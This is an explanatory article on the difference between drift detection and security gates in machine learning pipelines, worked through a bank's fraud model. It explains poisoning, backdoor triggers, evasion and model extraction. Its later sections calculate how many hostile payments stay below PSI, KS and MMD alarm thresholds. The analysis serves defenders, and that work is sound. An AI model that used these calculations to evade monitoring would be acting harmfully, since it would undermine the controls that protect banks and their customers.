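# Drift detection and security gates in machine learning pipelines: how they differ and what each protects against

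## The parts of a machine learning pipeline and the ways it can be manipulated

A machine learning model is a program that learns its rule for turning inputs into outputs from past examples, in a process called training, instead of getting the rule from a programmer. After training, customers, prices and habits change, and the model's answers tend to get worse. The usual safeguard is drift detection, which uses a statistical procedure called a drift detector to compare recent data or recent errors with a reference window of past data and raise an alarm when they differ enough. A security gate is a check that data, a file, a model or a request must pass before the system uses it, because some of these come from people who want the model to fail.

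Drift detection and security gates are both part of the MLOps (machine learning operations) pipeline, the automated chain that collects data and trains, stores, deploys, monitors and retrains a model. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers, divides the pipeline into eight steps and ends with monitoring. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) also lists eight stages but ends with feedback from live use to training, which matters a good deal for security.

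A bank might use a model to score 100,000 card payments a day. For each payment, the model receives features such as the amount, the merchant's category, the country of the terminal and whether the customer typed a PIN, and estimates how likely fraud is. A daily monitoring job compares the payments with those of a reference month, and the pipeline retrains the model every week.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
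|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Payment records; later, reports of fraud | Past payments with features and a label, "fraud" or "genuine" |
| Training | The labelled payments, training code, outside software packages | A model file and its results on payments held back for testing |
| Model registry (the store of model versions) | Model files with their test results | The version approved for release |
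| Deployment | The approved file | A running service |
| Live scoring | One payment at a time | A fraud score, then approval, an extra identity check or a block |
| Monitoring | The day's payments and scores, late labels, the reference month | Drift scores and alarms |
| Retraining | New labelled payments and a trigger (the calendar or an alarm) | A candidate model for the registry |

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) lists two sources of labels, the company's own fraud investigators and outside notices, such as those from card issuers. Both are slow. In the working system studied in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), only 1% of compromised cards were out of use an hour after the first fraud and 30% after a day; most took up to a week or ten days. If the bank has the same delays, retrains on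 Sunday and counts every payment without a complaint as genuine, fraud on about 70% of the cards that thieves first used on Saturday will be labeled genuine in the training data. The bank can wait a week before it trains on a payment, but its model will then always be a week behind.

Some labels never arrive because the bank blocks the payment, so no cardholder disputes it, and the bank may not find out whether it was right. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this from labels that are only late. Accuracy figures simply lag if the delay is unrelated to the model's decision and the true label, but they are biased if the model's rejections determine which labels are missing, and waiting doesn't remove the bias. One remedy is to check a random sample of payments, whatever score the model gave them.

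A candidate model has to pass tests before release. Google Cloud's guide calls for checks that it beats the current model, performs consistently across segments of the data and works with the live service. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes an approval step that combines automated tests with human review and covers security as well as performance. If the tests cover only accuracy, a model with a hidden fault can pass them.

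### Change that nobody intends

Write X for a payment's features and Y for its true label. The full pattern of payments is a joint distribution, and it splits into two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X)

Data drift is a change over time in P(X), the distribution of inputs. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (Lucas, Portier and colleagues, 2019) gives a harmless example from Belgian shops, where payments followed different patterns on working days, Saturdays, Sundays and school-holiday weekdays. A Sunday therefore looks different from the average of a reference month.

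Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, the bank might stop recording disputed payments for forgotten subscriptions as fraud and start recording them as billing complaints. The same payments would then have a different correct label, and a model that learned the old rule would misclassify them.

The share of each class, P(Y), can also change. For example, fraud might fall from 200 payments a day to 100 because a batch of leaked card numbers has expired, while fraudulent and genuine payments each look the same as before. The overall mix of inputs hardly changes, since no type of payment's share can move by more than 0.1 percentage points, but the correct scores change a lot. If a pattern is 500 times as common among frauds as among genuine payments, a payment that fits it had about a 50% chance of being fraud before the drop and has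 about a 33% chance after it. A change in class shares therefore usually changes P(Y|X) too, so these categories of drift overlap.

Sources use the term "concept drift" loosely. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) applies it to any sufficiently large change in P(X, Y), while Google Cloud applies it to changes in the inputs, defined above as data drift.

### Change that somebody intends

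Manipulation differs from drift because a person chooses the change for its effect on the model. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, groups attacks by whether they occur during training or after deployment. Grouping them by pipeline stage shows more precisely where they occur.

Evasion happens at live scoring, when an attacker alters an input so that the deployed model misjudges it. In the fraud case of *Adversarial classification* (2018), criminals learn that one huge payment attracts attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. An older paper with the same title, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), expresses the criminal's choice as a formula. Let W(x, x′) be the cost of turning payment x into x′, and ΔU the gain from getting past the model. The attacker looks for the cheapest x′ that the model accepts, and uses it only if W(x,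 x′) < ΔU. A thief who wants €900 from a stolen card, but expects a block, may settle for three payments of €250, giving up €150 to get €750. An input altered on purpose to cause a wrong output is called an adversarial example. With images, the alteration can be too slight for a person to see.

Poisoning enters at data collection and takes effect at the next training run. The attacker plants or alters training data to change what the model learns, and doesn't necessarily have to break into anything to do it. For example, a fraud ring could use its own cards to make hundreds of odd purchases, such as at gift-card shops at three in the morning, and never dispute them. The pipeline would correctly label these purchases genuine. After retraining, the model may give a lower fraud score to the same pattern on a stolen card. If the model is retrained weekly, the ring can try again each week. NIST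 collects real incidents, including one involving Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers planted samples after release and relied on the system continuing to update itself. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes the same loop in systems built on language models, where hostile feedback from live use can return as training data.

Some poisoning makes the model worse overall, which usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. A backdoor is harder to detect because it changes the model's behaviour only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as an amount ending in 37 cents together with one rare merchant code. To plant a backdoor through data and use it, an attacker needs access to the training data and later to a live input that carries the trigger. In between, the model can still score ordinary payments well.

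In file tampering, an attacker changes the stored model, or a software package that the training job loads, instead of the data. The attack enters at the registry or at training, and the standard protection is a digital signature on the file. Outsiders can do this through a supplier or with a stolen login. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites work by IBM's security researchers on commercial platforms where valid credentials were enough to poison training data and steal models.

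Model copying, which NIST calls model extraction, happens during live scoring and looks like normal use. The attacker sends many queries, records the answers and uses them to build a substitute that behaves much like the original. Attackers often use the copy to prepare another attack, searching it in private for inputs that evade detection and trying only the best ones on the bank.

### What the attacker knows and controls

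NIST lists six attacker capabilities relevant to these attacks: control of the training data, the model, live inputs and source code; the ability to send queries; and the ability to set the labels of planted examples. An ordinary card thief controls live inputs and can send crude queries, because each payment is either approved or declined. Payments that go undisputed also give the thief a little influence over the training data. A malicious supplier controls the model file or the code and may never make a payment.

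Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing beyond the answers to queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the fraudster and the bank know all of each other's parameters. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer enough of a classifier to attack it. Defenders still test against white-box attacks to see how much damage is possible in the worst case.

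An adaptive attacker also knows about the defence and plans around it. A former employee of the bank, for example, would know which month the monitoring uses as its reference, how large a difference sets off the alarm and on which day the model is retrained.

### Monitors and gates

A drift detector measures a population of inputs after they have been processed. The bank's daily job reduces 100,000 payments to a few scores that measure how far two sets of data differ, perhaps a population stability index (PSI), a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test or a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). By then the bank has approved or blocked every payment. An alarm applies to the whole day and doesn't identify individual payments. Fifty altered payments are 0.05% of the day's traffic, so on their own they cannot move any category's share by more than 0.05 percentage points.

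A gate checks one item, or one delivery, before use. The fraud model itself filters payments, while a gate around it checks whether a request has been shaped to mislead the model, or whether a model file is the one that the training job produced. Gates can miss gradual changes. If customers slowly move from PIN to contactless payment, no single payment is worth refusing, and only a comparison of populations shows the change.

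*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their foreign partners, maps risks to six lifecycle stages. It places data drift in the last two, deployment and operation. Maliciously modified data appears from data collection onwards, well before a monitor on live traffic has anything to measure.

The more fundamental difference between drift detection and security gates is what they assume causes the data to change. Dalvi and colleagues observed that learning methods built for concept drift let the data change over time, but do not let the change depend on the classifier. Ordinary drift is a distribution Pₜ(X, Y) that varies with the date t. With an adversary it becomes Pₜ(X, Y; f), where f is the model in use, and replacing f changes the data. School holidays happen regardless of what the bank's model does, but thieves notice what it blocks. Tax and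 colleagues call the two cases natural and adversarial drift, and describe the second as a cycle in which the company acts, fraudsters adapt and the company has to adapt again. A drift threshold based on past harmless variation is reasonable for holidays, but an adaptive attacker can use it to judge how much change will go unnoticed, so a gate's designer has to expect that attacker from the start.

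Two numbers describe how well either control works. The detection rate is the share of hostile or truly changed cases that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Moving the threshold usually improves one at the expense of the other. The same false-alarm rate can produce very different numbers of false alarms in a monitor and a gate. At 1%, a drift test that runs once a day gives three or four false alarms a year, while a gate that checks about 100,000 harmless payments a day stops about 1,000 of them daily. If another 50 payments that day are hostile and the gate catches 45, only about 4% of the payments it stops are hostile, and someone has to deal with the customers whose harmless payments were stopped.

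In practice, monitors and gates can overlap. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists extra validation, retraining, rollback to an earlier model and removal from service among the possible responses to an alarm, and a bank could set its alarm to hold back a whole batch of training data. Gates also use statistics. The guidance from NSA, CISA and FBI recommends anomaly detection before training to remove individual suspicious records. But connecting a drift alarm to a block changes only what happens after the alarm. The threshold is still based on harmless variation, and an attacker can still try to stay under it. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the exploitation of drift, poisoning and adversarial examples among the threats to a pipeline.

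The protection a data check provides depends on the action it triggers. Google Cloud's data-validation step stops the pipeline so that people can investigate if new data lacks an expected feature or contains unexpected values. If the data has the right form but its statistics have shifted significantly, the step triggers retraining on it. Retraining is reasonable when shopping habits have changed, but if a fraud ring caused the shift, the bank's model will be trained on the ring's data.

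## How drift detection works and what it is built to catch

Before a shift in the data can trigger retraining, a drift detector has to notice it. Whether it does depends on which data it compares, how it scores the difference and where its owner sets the threshold. For the bank's fraud model, a daily run goes like this:

1. Load the reference window, the 3 million or so payments of the reference month.
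2. Collect the recent window, the last day's 100,000 payments.
3. Compute a statistic that grows as the two windows differ. Some statistics need a summary first, such as the share of payments in each of ten ranges of amount.
4. Compare the statistic with a threshold. Some tools set the threshold on the distance itself. Others convert the distance to a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed.
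5. Raise an alarm if the distance is too large or the p-value too small.
6. Investigate, then repair the data, retrain the model or leave everything as it is.

A pipeline that retrains automatically skips the investigation, which provides most of the useful information. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) divides this investigation into finding when the data changed, how severely and in which records, and describing the change so that a person understands it. At the bank, an alarm might show only that payment amounts have shifted. An analyst could then find that the shift is confined to one payment processor, which has started sending amounts in cents instead of euros. Retraining the model would be the wrong response because the fault is in the data, which needs to be repaired.

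### Choosing the reference window

The reference window can be fixed, growing or sliding, and the choice determines which changes the job can detect. Suppose contactless payments start at 40% of the total and gain 0.1 percentage points a day. A fixed window, like the bank's reference month, does not move, so the gap between it and the current day reaches about 10 points after 100 days. A growing window adds each new day, so its average rises half as fast and the gap is about 5 points. A sliding window moves forward with the data. If the job compares each day with the day before, the gap stays at 0.1 points however long the change continues.

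If customers change their habits for good, a detector with a fixed window raises an alarm every day until somebody replaces the reference. A sliding window raises one alarm for a sudden change and then treats the new state as normal.

The length of the windows also matters, since shorter windows react faster but are noisier. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) shows a further difficulty, using a stream whose average climbs from 0 to 10. If a detector splits the stream in the middle and compares the halves, their averages differ by only about 5, because each average smooths over the climb within its half. Different windows would give a different answer. The paper concludes that an alarm shows only that the chosen windows differ, and that usually nobody can verify whether the underlying process changed, because real data comes without a record of its true drifts. This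 objection is fair for slow, diffuse drift, but weaker when an investigation finds a cause, as with the processor that switched to cents.

A well-chosen window can also hide changes that the operator doesn't care about. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) looked for leaks in a water network, where pressure follows daily and weekly cycles. They compared two consecutive windows of equal length. With one-day windows the detector reacted to weekends, but with one-week windows, which each contain a full weekly cycle, it mainly picked out the leak. The bank could do the same by comparing whole weeks, or Sundays with Sundays, though an attacker can exploit a pattern that the windows cancel out.

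### Scoring the difference with PSI, KS and MMD

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring. It divides the values of one feature into bins and compares the share of records in each. If eᵢ is the reference share of bin i and aᵢ the recent share, then:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Suppose 50% of payments in the reference month were under €20, 35% were between €20 and €100, and 15% were above €100, while yesterday's shares were 40%, 35% and 25%. The first bin contributes −0.10 · ln(0.8) ≈ 0.022, the second contributes 0, and the third contributes 0.10 · ln(1.67) ≈ 0.051, so the PSI is about 0.07. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. By that rule, a shift of a tenth of all payments from the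 lowest bin to the highest is not a substantial change.

PSI does not detect movement within a bin. It also does not measure how far values move between bins, because its formula does not use the order of the bins. If the extra 10% of payments had landed in a bin that also started at 15% but was next to the lowest one, the score would have been the same.

The fixed cut-offs have another weakness, which the review cites from Yurdakul and Naranjo. PSI varies by chance, and the amount depends on the number of records and bins. With B bins, n recent records and m reference records, the average score when nothing has changed is about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For ten bins and 50 recent records, this is about 0.18. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulates 30 days of monitoring on US census data with 14 features. With an alarm threshold of 0.2 and batches of 50 records, PSI raised a false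 alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it raised one on about 12 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 or more almost never. The bank has the reverse problem, because at 100,000 payments a day the chance level is about 0.0001, so a threshold of 0.1 misses changes that score nearly a thousand times that level.

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. Let F(x) be the cumulative distribution, the share of values no greater than x. As NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, part of a monitoring tool's documentation, explains, the statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves:

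D = maxₓ |F_reference(x) − F_recent(x)|

In the example, the share of payments up to €100 fell from 85% to 75%, so D is at least 0.10. The test raises an alarm at the 5% level when D exceeds roughly 1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m). This threshold is about 0.06 for two windows of 1,000 payments, but 0.0044 for the bank's windows. A shift of less than half a percentage point is therefore enough to set off the alarm, and an ordinary weekend can easily cause a shift of that size.

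Because D measures only the widest gap, KS is weak in the tails. If the largest 1% of payments became ten times larger, D would not exceed 0.01. The test also compares one feature at a time, so it misses changes in correlation. If large payments came by day and small ones at night in the reference month, and the pattern then reversed while the overall mix of amounts and of hours stayed the same, KS would be zero for both features, although almost every payment would look different from those in the reference month. PSI computed feature by feature has the same limitation.

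Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two records are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. With x and x′ drawn from the reference window and y and y′ from the recent one:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

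The first two terms measure how similar records are within each window, and the third measures how similar they are across windows. If both windows have the same distribution, the terms cancel. To set a threshold, the detector shuffles records between the windows many times and checks how often the shuffled data scores as high as the real data.

With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, MMD would detect any change in P(X), including the reversed pattern of day and night. With limited data, detection depends on the kernel width σ, and MMD can miss a change in one feature because it hardly alters the distance between records with dozens of features. Singh gradually shifted one feature, age, by 5 to 20 years. KS detected the drift on up to 90% of the days when it was present, whereas MMD at its default settings almost never did. The comparison favours KS, which is designed to detect a shift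 in a single feature. KS would have missed the drift if Singh had changed only the correlation between features.

### What monitoring tools do by default

Many teams will run their monitoring tool's default settings, so the defaults matter. Evidently AI's open-source monitoring library chooses its method by the size of the reference data. Up to 1,000 rows, it uses the KS test for numerical features, chi-squared for categories and a Z test for features with two values. Above 1,000 rows, it uses distances instead of significance tests. *Data Drift*, an older page of Evidently AI's documentation, lists these as the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two cumulative curves, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the relative changes in the shares of categories. According to the company's blog, the library switches because KS is too sensitive on large datasets, and the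 bank's threshold of 0.0044 suggests the same.

Google Cloud's *Monitor features* describes a service that stores model inputs and measures drift in categorical ones by the L-infinity distance, the largest change in any one category's share. DataEval, a Python library for checking datasets, has a detector that divides the Wasserstein distance between training and live data by the distance between training and validation data. A ratio of 1 means the live data differs from the training data no more than the validation data does.

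| Tool | Reference | Default measure | Default threshold | Alarm for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidently AI, up to 1,000 reference rows | Dataset the user supplies | KS, chi-squared or Z test | p-value of 0.05 or less | At least half of the features drift |
| Evidently AI, more than 1,000 reference rows | Dataset the user supplies | Wasserstein or Jensen–Shannon | Distance of 0.1 or more | At least half of the features drift |
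| Google Cloud, feature store | Previous snapshot | Jensen–Shannon or L-infinity | 0.3 | Each feature has its own threshold |
| DataEval, Wasserstein detector | Training and validation data | Ratio of distances | 1.4 | Any one feature drifts |

Google's feature store compares each snapshot with the previous one, so its reference point moves over time. With daily snapshots and the default threshold, the share of contactless payments would have to jump by 30 percentage points overnight to trigger an alert, and a slow rise of 0.1 points a day would never trigger one. Google's separate model-monitoring service compares current data with a baseline dataset and has no default alert threshold.

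The rule for when drift in individual features triggers a dataset alarm matters as much as the test. If the bank's model has 40 features and the bank tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm on a day without drift is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, assuming the features are independent. An "any feature" rule would be unusable with that test, and DataEval pairs the rule with a margin of 40% above the usual distance. Evidently's rule that half of the features must drift prevents nearly all such false alarms, but 19 of the 40 features could change completely without a dataset alarm. Users can change the share, and Evidently's report still lists each drifting feature.

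Another standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Singh reports that it cut false alarms substantially but led to missed drift. However, the paper's detailed counts don't support this, because KS and MMD had the same number of false-alarm days with and without the correction at every batch size.

### Changes that drift detection catches well

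Drift detection works best when a change affects many records at once and nobody is trying to hide it. Its main advantage is speed, because comparing inputs requires no labels. The bank can therefore learn within a day that its payments look different.

A broken sensor is a typical case. The sensor might be a physical device in a factory or water network or, at the bank, a batch of card terminals that report "no PIN" for every payment after a faulty software update. The share of payments with a PIN drops sharply, and any of the tests above will detect the drop. But if the terminals leave the field blank instead, Evidently and NannyML both drop the missing values before comparing the rest, and may report no drift. Evidently AI advises users to run a separate check for missing values and suggests another for changes in correlation.

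A change of units is easy to detect if it affects every payment. If all amounts arrive in cents, a €30 purchase becomes 3,000 and the old and new distributions barely overlap. The change is harder to detect if it affects only one processor that handles 5% of payments. With ten equally filled bins, nearly all of that processor's payments land in the top bin, whose share rises from 10% to 14.5% while each of the others falls to 9.5%. The PSI is about 0.02, well inside the "no substantial change" band. The KS gap is about 0.045, ten times the threshold for windows of this size. The Wasserstein distance would also react strongly, since it measures how far the values moved. The bank could make the fault obvious on all of these tests by running them separately for each processor.

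Seasonal demand produces real drift that is often harmless. In December the bank will see more payments in toy shops and on foreign websites, and an alarm is correct in that P(X) has changed. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer call this reoccurring drift, as distinct from abrupt or slow changes. The right fix is more often a better reference, such as data from the previous December, than a new model.

Input alarms are perhaps most valuable when a bank gains a new group of customers. If the bank takes over another lender's student cards, the model has to score people unlike those in its training data. It may do this well or badly, and the bank won't have enough fraud reports to tell for weeks. An input alarm gives the bank a reason to have investigators check a sample of the new payments by hand in the meantime.

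### Detectors that follow the model's errors

PSI, KS and MMD compare inputs, so they can detect data drift but cannot directly detect concept drift. Other detectors track the model's errors, which requires the correct label for every prediction they count.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) keeps a running error rate p over the i labelled cases since its last reset, together with its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest, and raises an alarm when

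p + s ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min

Suppose a model has made 2% errors over 10,000 labelled cases, which gives s = 0.0014 and an alarm level of 0.0242. If its true error rate then doubles to 4%, the alarm is triggered after about 1,600 more cases. The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) counts the cases between one error and the next and reacts when errors come closer together, which is meant to help with gradual change. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results, splits it at different points and compares the older and newer parts. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part, so the user doesn't have to choose a window length.

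The overall error rate is a poor measure of fraud detection because fraud is rare. If the bank's model goes from missing 60 of a day's 200 frauds to missing 120, its error rate over 100,000 payments rises by only 0.06 percentage points. The bank would do better to track the share of frauds the model catches.

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared these detectors with one that sees only inputs, on artificial streams of 20,000 cases. In some streams the rule for the correct answer changed halfway through (concept drift), in some the inputs shifted but the rule stayed the same, and in some nothing changed. At default settings, the false-alarm rate was 100% for EDDM, 65% for DDM and 18% for ADWIN. ADWIN also missed 60% of the changes in one of the two kinds of concept drift. The input-only detector, a classifier that tries to tell recent inputs from old ones, raised no false alarms and detected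 shifted inputs after 1,000 cases, but missed every concept drift. The test was small, with ten runs of each stream, and Oda's own detector performed best. Still, the input-only result was almost inevitable, for reasons the next experiment shows.

Error-based detectors can also lead a team to retrain a model when retraining barely helps. In Oda's streams, they raised alarms when only the inputs had shifted, because a model can make more mistakes on unfamiliar cases even if the rule it learned still holds. Retraining after such a shift used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. When the rule had changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% on one kind of stream.

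Better accuracy after an alarm doesn't prove that the detector found real drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that detectors that fire often cause more frequent retraining on fresh data, which helps by itself. On a standard stream of electricity-market data, adding DDM raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to 82.4%, but guessing that each label would repeat the previous one scored 84.8%.

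Late labels delay these alarms by the same amount. Oda's detector, which uses labels to look for concept drift, found it after 1,300 cases when labels were immediate, 2,300 when they came 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 cases late. A bank that waits a week for labels therefore learns of a rise in errors a week later than it would with immediate labels.

### Card payments with missing labels

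The most direct evidence of how much a bank can learn from inputs alone during that wait comes from *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026). Solozobov used a public set of 590,540 online card transactions over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He divided the data into six 30-day windows, trained a simple fraud model on the first and monitored the other five. Three monitors worked without labels. One tracked the distribution of the model's scores, another applied PSI to 52 features, and the third tracked the model's uncertainty.

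The monitors fed into a score between 0 and 1 that measures how far a bank could trust its evidence about the model. The score combines the share of decisions with known outcomes, the age of the latest labels, the model's reliability and how closely current data resemble the reference data. A penalty lowers the score further when reliability or the share of known outcomes is too low. Solozobov calculated one version with the true labels and another in which the label-free monitors estimated reliability and resemblance.

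Solozobov then altered the five later windows in three ways, each growing stronger from window to window:

- For input drift, random noise in three features, with a standard deviation that rose from 0.3 to 2 times the feature's own.
- For mixed drift, somewhat weaker noise in the features together with flipped labels on 3% to 30% of transactions.
- For concept drift, a growing share of frauds relabelled as genuine, with every feature untouched. The recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2%.

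A window counted as detected if the label-free score fell more than 0.05 below its value for the same window without the alteration.

| Scenario | Windows detected | Label-free score, last window | Score with true labels, last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | – | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Input drift | 5 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| Mixed drift | 5 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Concept drift, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

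The perfect results for input and mixed drift warrant some caution. These were easy cases, since feature PSI reached 12.9 to 15.1 under input drift, more than 50 times the alarm threshold of 0.25. This is probably partly because two of the three altered features take only a few distinct values in the original data, so even slight noise moves most records out of their usual bins. The definition of detection is also generous because it compares each altered window with an unaltered copy of itself, which no bank has. Even in unaltered data, the score fell from 0.751 to 0.294 over the five windows as labels became older and scarcer, and a live monitor would have to distinguish drift from that decline.

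The zero for concept drift is a different kind of result, because it follows from the mathematics and would hold for any label-free test of inputs. Let T be such a test, which takes n independent payments and returns 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. Then

P(alarm) = ∫ T(x₁, …, xₙ) dP(x₁) … dP(xₙ)

Only P(X) appears on the right-hand side. If P(X) is the same before and after the change, the probability of an alarm is also the same, so the test's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. More data or a better statistic makes no difference. Adding the fixed model's scores or uncertainty doesn't help, since the model computes both from X. For example, when the bank reclassifies disputed subscriptions, only the labels change, so P(X) stays the same. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about detecting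 attacks on computer networks, where a change that doesn't affect the observed data can still put the model's decision boundary in the wrong place.

Solozobov's third scenario is therefore better read as a demonstration than a measurement. The relabelling also changed the share of fraud, P(Y), as Solozobov notes, so it was not pure concept drift. That doesn't affect the result, because the monitors received the same inputs as in the unaltered data.

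A separate simulation withheld labels for 30 to 180 days. Without drift, the score fell from 0.510 at 30 days to 0.418 at 60 and 0.040 at 180. With concept drift, it was 0.242 at 60 days. These results depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions, especially a formula that halves the value of labels every 35 days. Solozobov suggests checking some true outcomes more often than every 30 days instead of waiting up to 180 days for the full set, but presents this as a hypothesis to test on other data. Whatever the right interval, a bank needs some labels early to notice concept drift.

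Solozobov describes the third scenario as a simulation of evasion, but the experiment had no live attackers. The noise was random and not designed to avoid detection, and the relabelling did not change the payments themselves. A thief who changes tactics does alter some inputs, which shifts P(X) a little, so a real attack would fall somewhere between the scenario that the monitors always caught and the one they could not catch. Where it falls depends on how many of the day's 100,000 payments the thief needs to change.

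## Whether drift tests notice hostile inputs in live traffic

A thief who needs to change only a few payments benefits when a drift test compares whole days, because ordinary customers' payments make up nearly all of the day's 100,000 and dilute the hostile ones.

Write P for the distribution of ordinary payments, Q for that of hostile payments and e for the hostile share of the day's traffic. The recent window is then a sample from a mixture:

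P_recent = (1 − e) · P + e · Q

If the reference month contains only ordinary payments, the KS test compares this mixture with P. At any value x, the gap between the two cumulative curves is

F_recent(x) − F_P(x) = e · (F_Q(x) − F_P(x))

Two cumulative curves can never differ by more than 1, so the true KS distance is at most e, however strange the hostile payments are. MMD shrinks in the same way. Substituting the mixture into the formula for MMD² multiplies the result by e², so

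MMD(P, (1 − e)P + eQ) = e · MMD(P, Q)

Chance differences between two windows of n payments each shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The n needed to detect a hostile share e therefore grows roughly as 1/e², so halving the share roughly quadruples the number of payments needed.

At the bank, 50 hostile payments a day make e = 0.0005, so the true KS gap is at most 0.0005, about a ninth of the alarm threshold of 0.0044. Collecting recent payments for longer would lower the threshold, but only to about 0.0008, because the reference month has just 3 million payments. To lower it to 0.0005, the bank would need about 15 million payments, or five months of traffic, in each window. If the thieves were already active during the reference month, the gap would be even smaller, because both windows would contain their payments.

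### How much hostile traffic triggers a PSI alarm

Suppose the bank divides payment amounts into ten bins that each hold 10% of the reference payments, and all hostile payments land in the same bin. The share of that bin rises to 0.1 + 0.9e, and the share of each other bin falls to 0.1 · (1 − e). The PSI formula then gives

PSI = 0.9e · ln((1 + 9e) / (1 − e))

For small e this is close to 9e², so a tenth of the hostile traffic produces only a hundredth of the score.

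| Hostile share | Hostile payments a day | PSI | Largest possible KS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50 | 0.000002 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| 12.5% | 12,500 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 18.7% | 18,700 | 0.20 | 0.187 |

The score reaches 0.1, the top of the "no substantial change" band, when one payment in eight is hostile. Singh's simulation used the same ten equally filled bins and set the alarm at 0.2. With those settings, thieves could make 18,000 of the day's 100,000 payments without triggering an alarm.

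Singh also tested adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell recent records from reference records and raises an alarm if the classifier's AUC reaches 0.6. Despite its name, the method involves no attacker. The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random recent record above a random reference record, so guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary payments look the same in both windows, so even a classifier that recognised every hostile payment would reach only 0.5 + e/2, where e is the hostile share of the recent window. Hostile payments must therefore make up about 20% of that window to raise the alarm.

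*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* reports that Yurdakul and Naranjo propose replacing fixed PSI cut-offs with critical values that fall as the samples grow. For ten bins and the bank's windows, the 5% critical value is about 0.00017. At that threshold, a hostile share of about 0.3%, or 300 payments a day, would trigger an alarm on roughly half of all days, but so would harmless changes of the same size.

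PSI rises more when the hostile payments fall in a category that is normally rare. If 1% of the day's payments are hostile and all carry a merchant code that normally accounts for 0.1% of payments, PSI computed on that code against all others is about 0.024, nearly 30 times the score in the table. Even then, PSI passes 0.1 only when the hostile share reaches about 2.9%.

### Why larger windows help only up to a point

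With two windows of 10,000 payments each, the KS test's 5% significance threshold is about 0.019. The test will usually miss a hostile share below 1.9%, even if every hostile payment lies far outside the normal range. This limit falls to about 0.6% with windows of 100,000 payments and about 0.19% with windows of a million.

However, the number of hostile payments at the limit rises from about 190 to 600 and then 1,900. Larger windows therefore help against a steady attack but not against a short burst. If thieves make 300 unusual payments within one hour, those payments make up about 7% of that hour's traffic but only 0.3% of the day's. The bank's daily test would probably miss them, while an hourly test that compares traffic with the same hour in the reference month could catch them.

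Larger windows also make the test sensitive to harmless changes. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) gives an example from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Drift tests found a difference between MNIST's predefined training and test sets, which researchers usually assume have the same distribution. Many of the images that stood out most were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centred in the test set. A KS test on the sixes confirmed the difference, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it did not harm the model.

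If harmless weekend variation regularly produces KS gaps of 0.02, the bank has to set its alarm threshold above 0.02 or put up with constant false alarms. With the higher threshold, about 2,000 hostile payments a day can go unnoticed. Larger windows won't help, because the harmless variation doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

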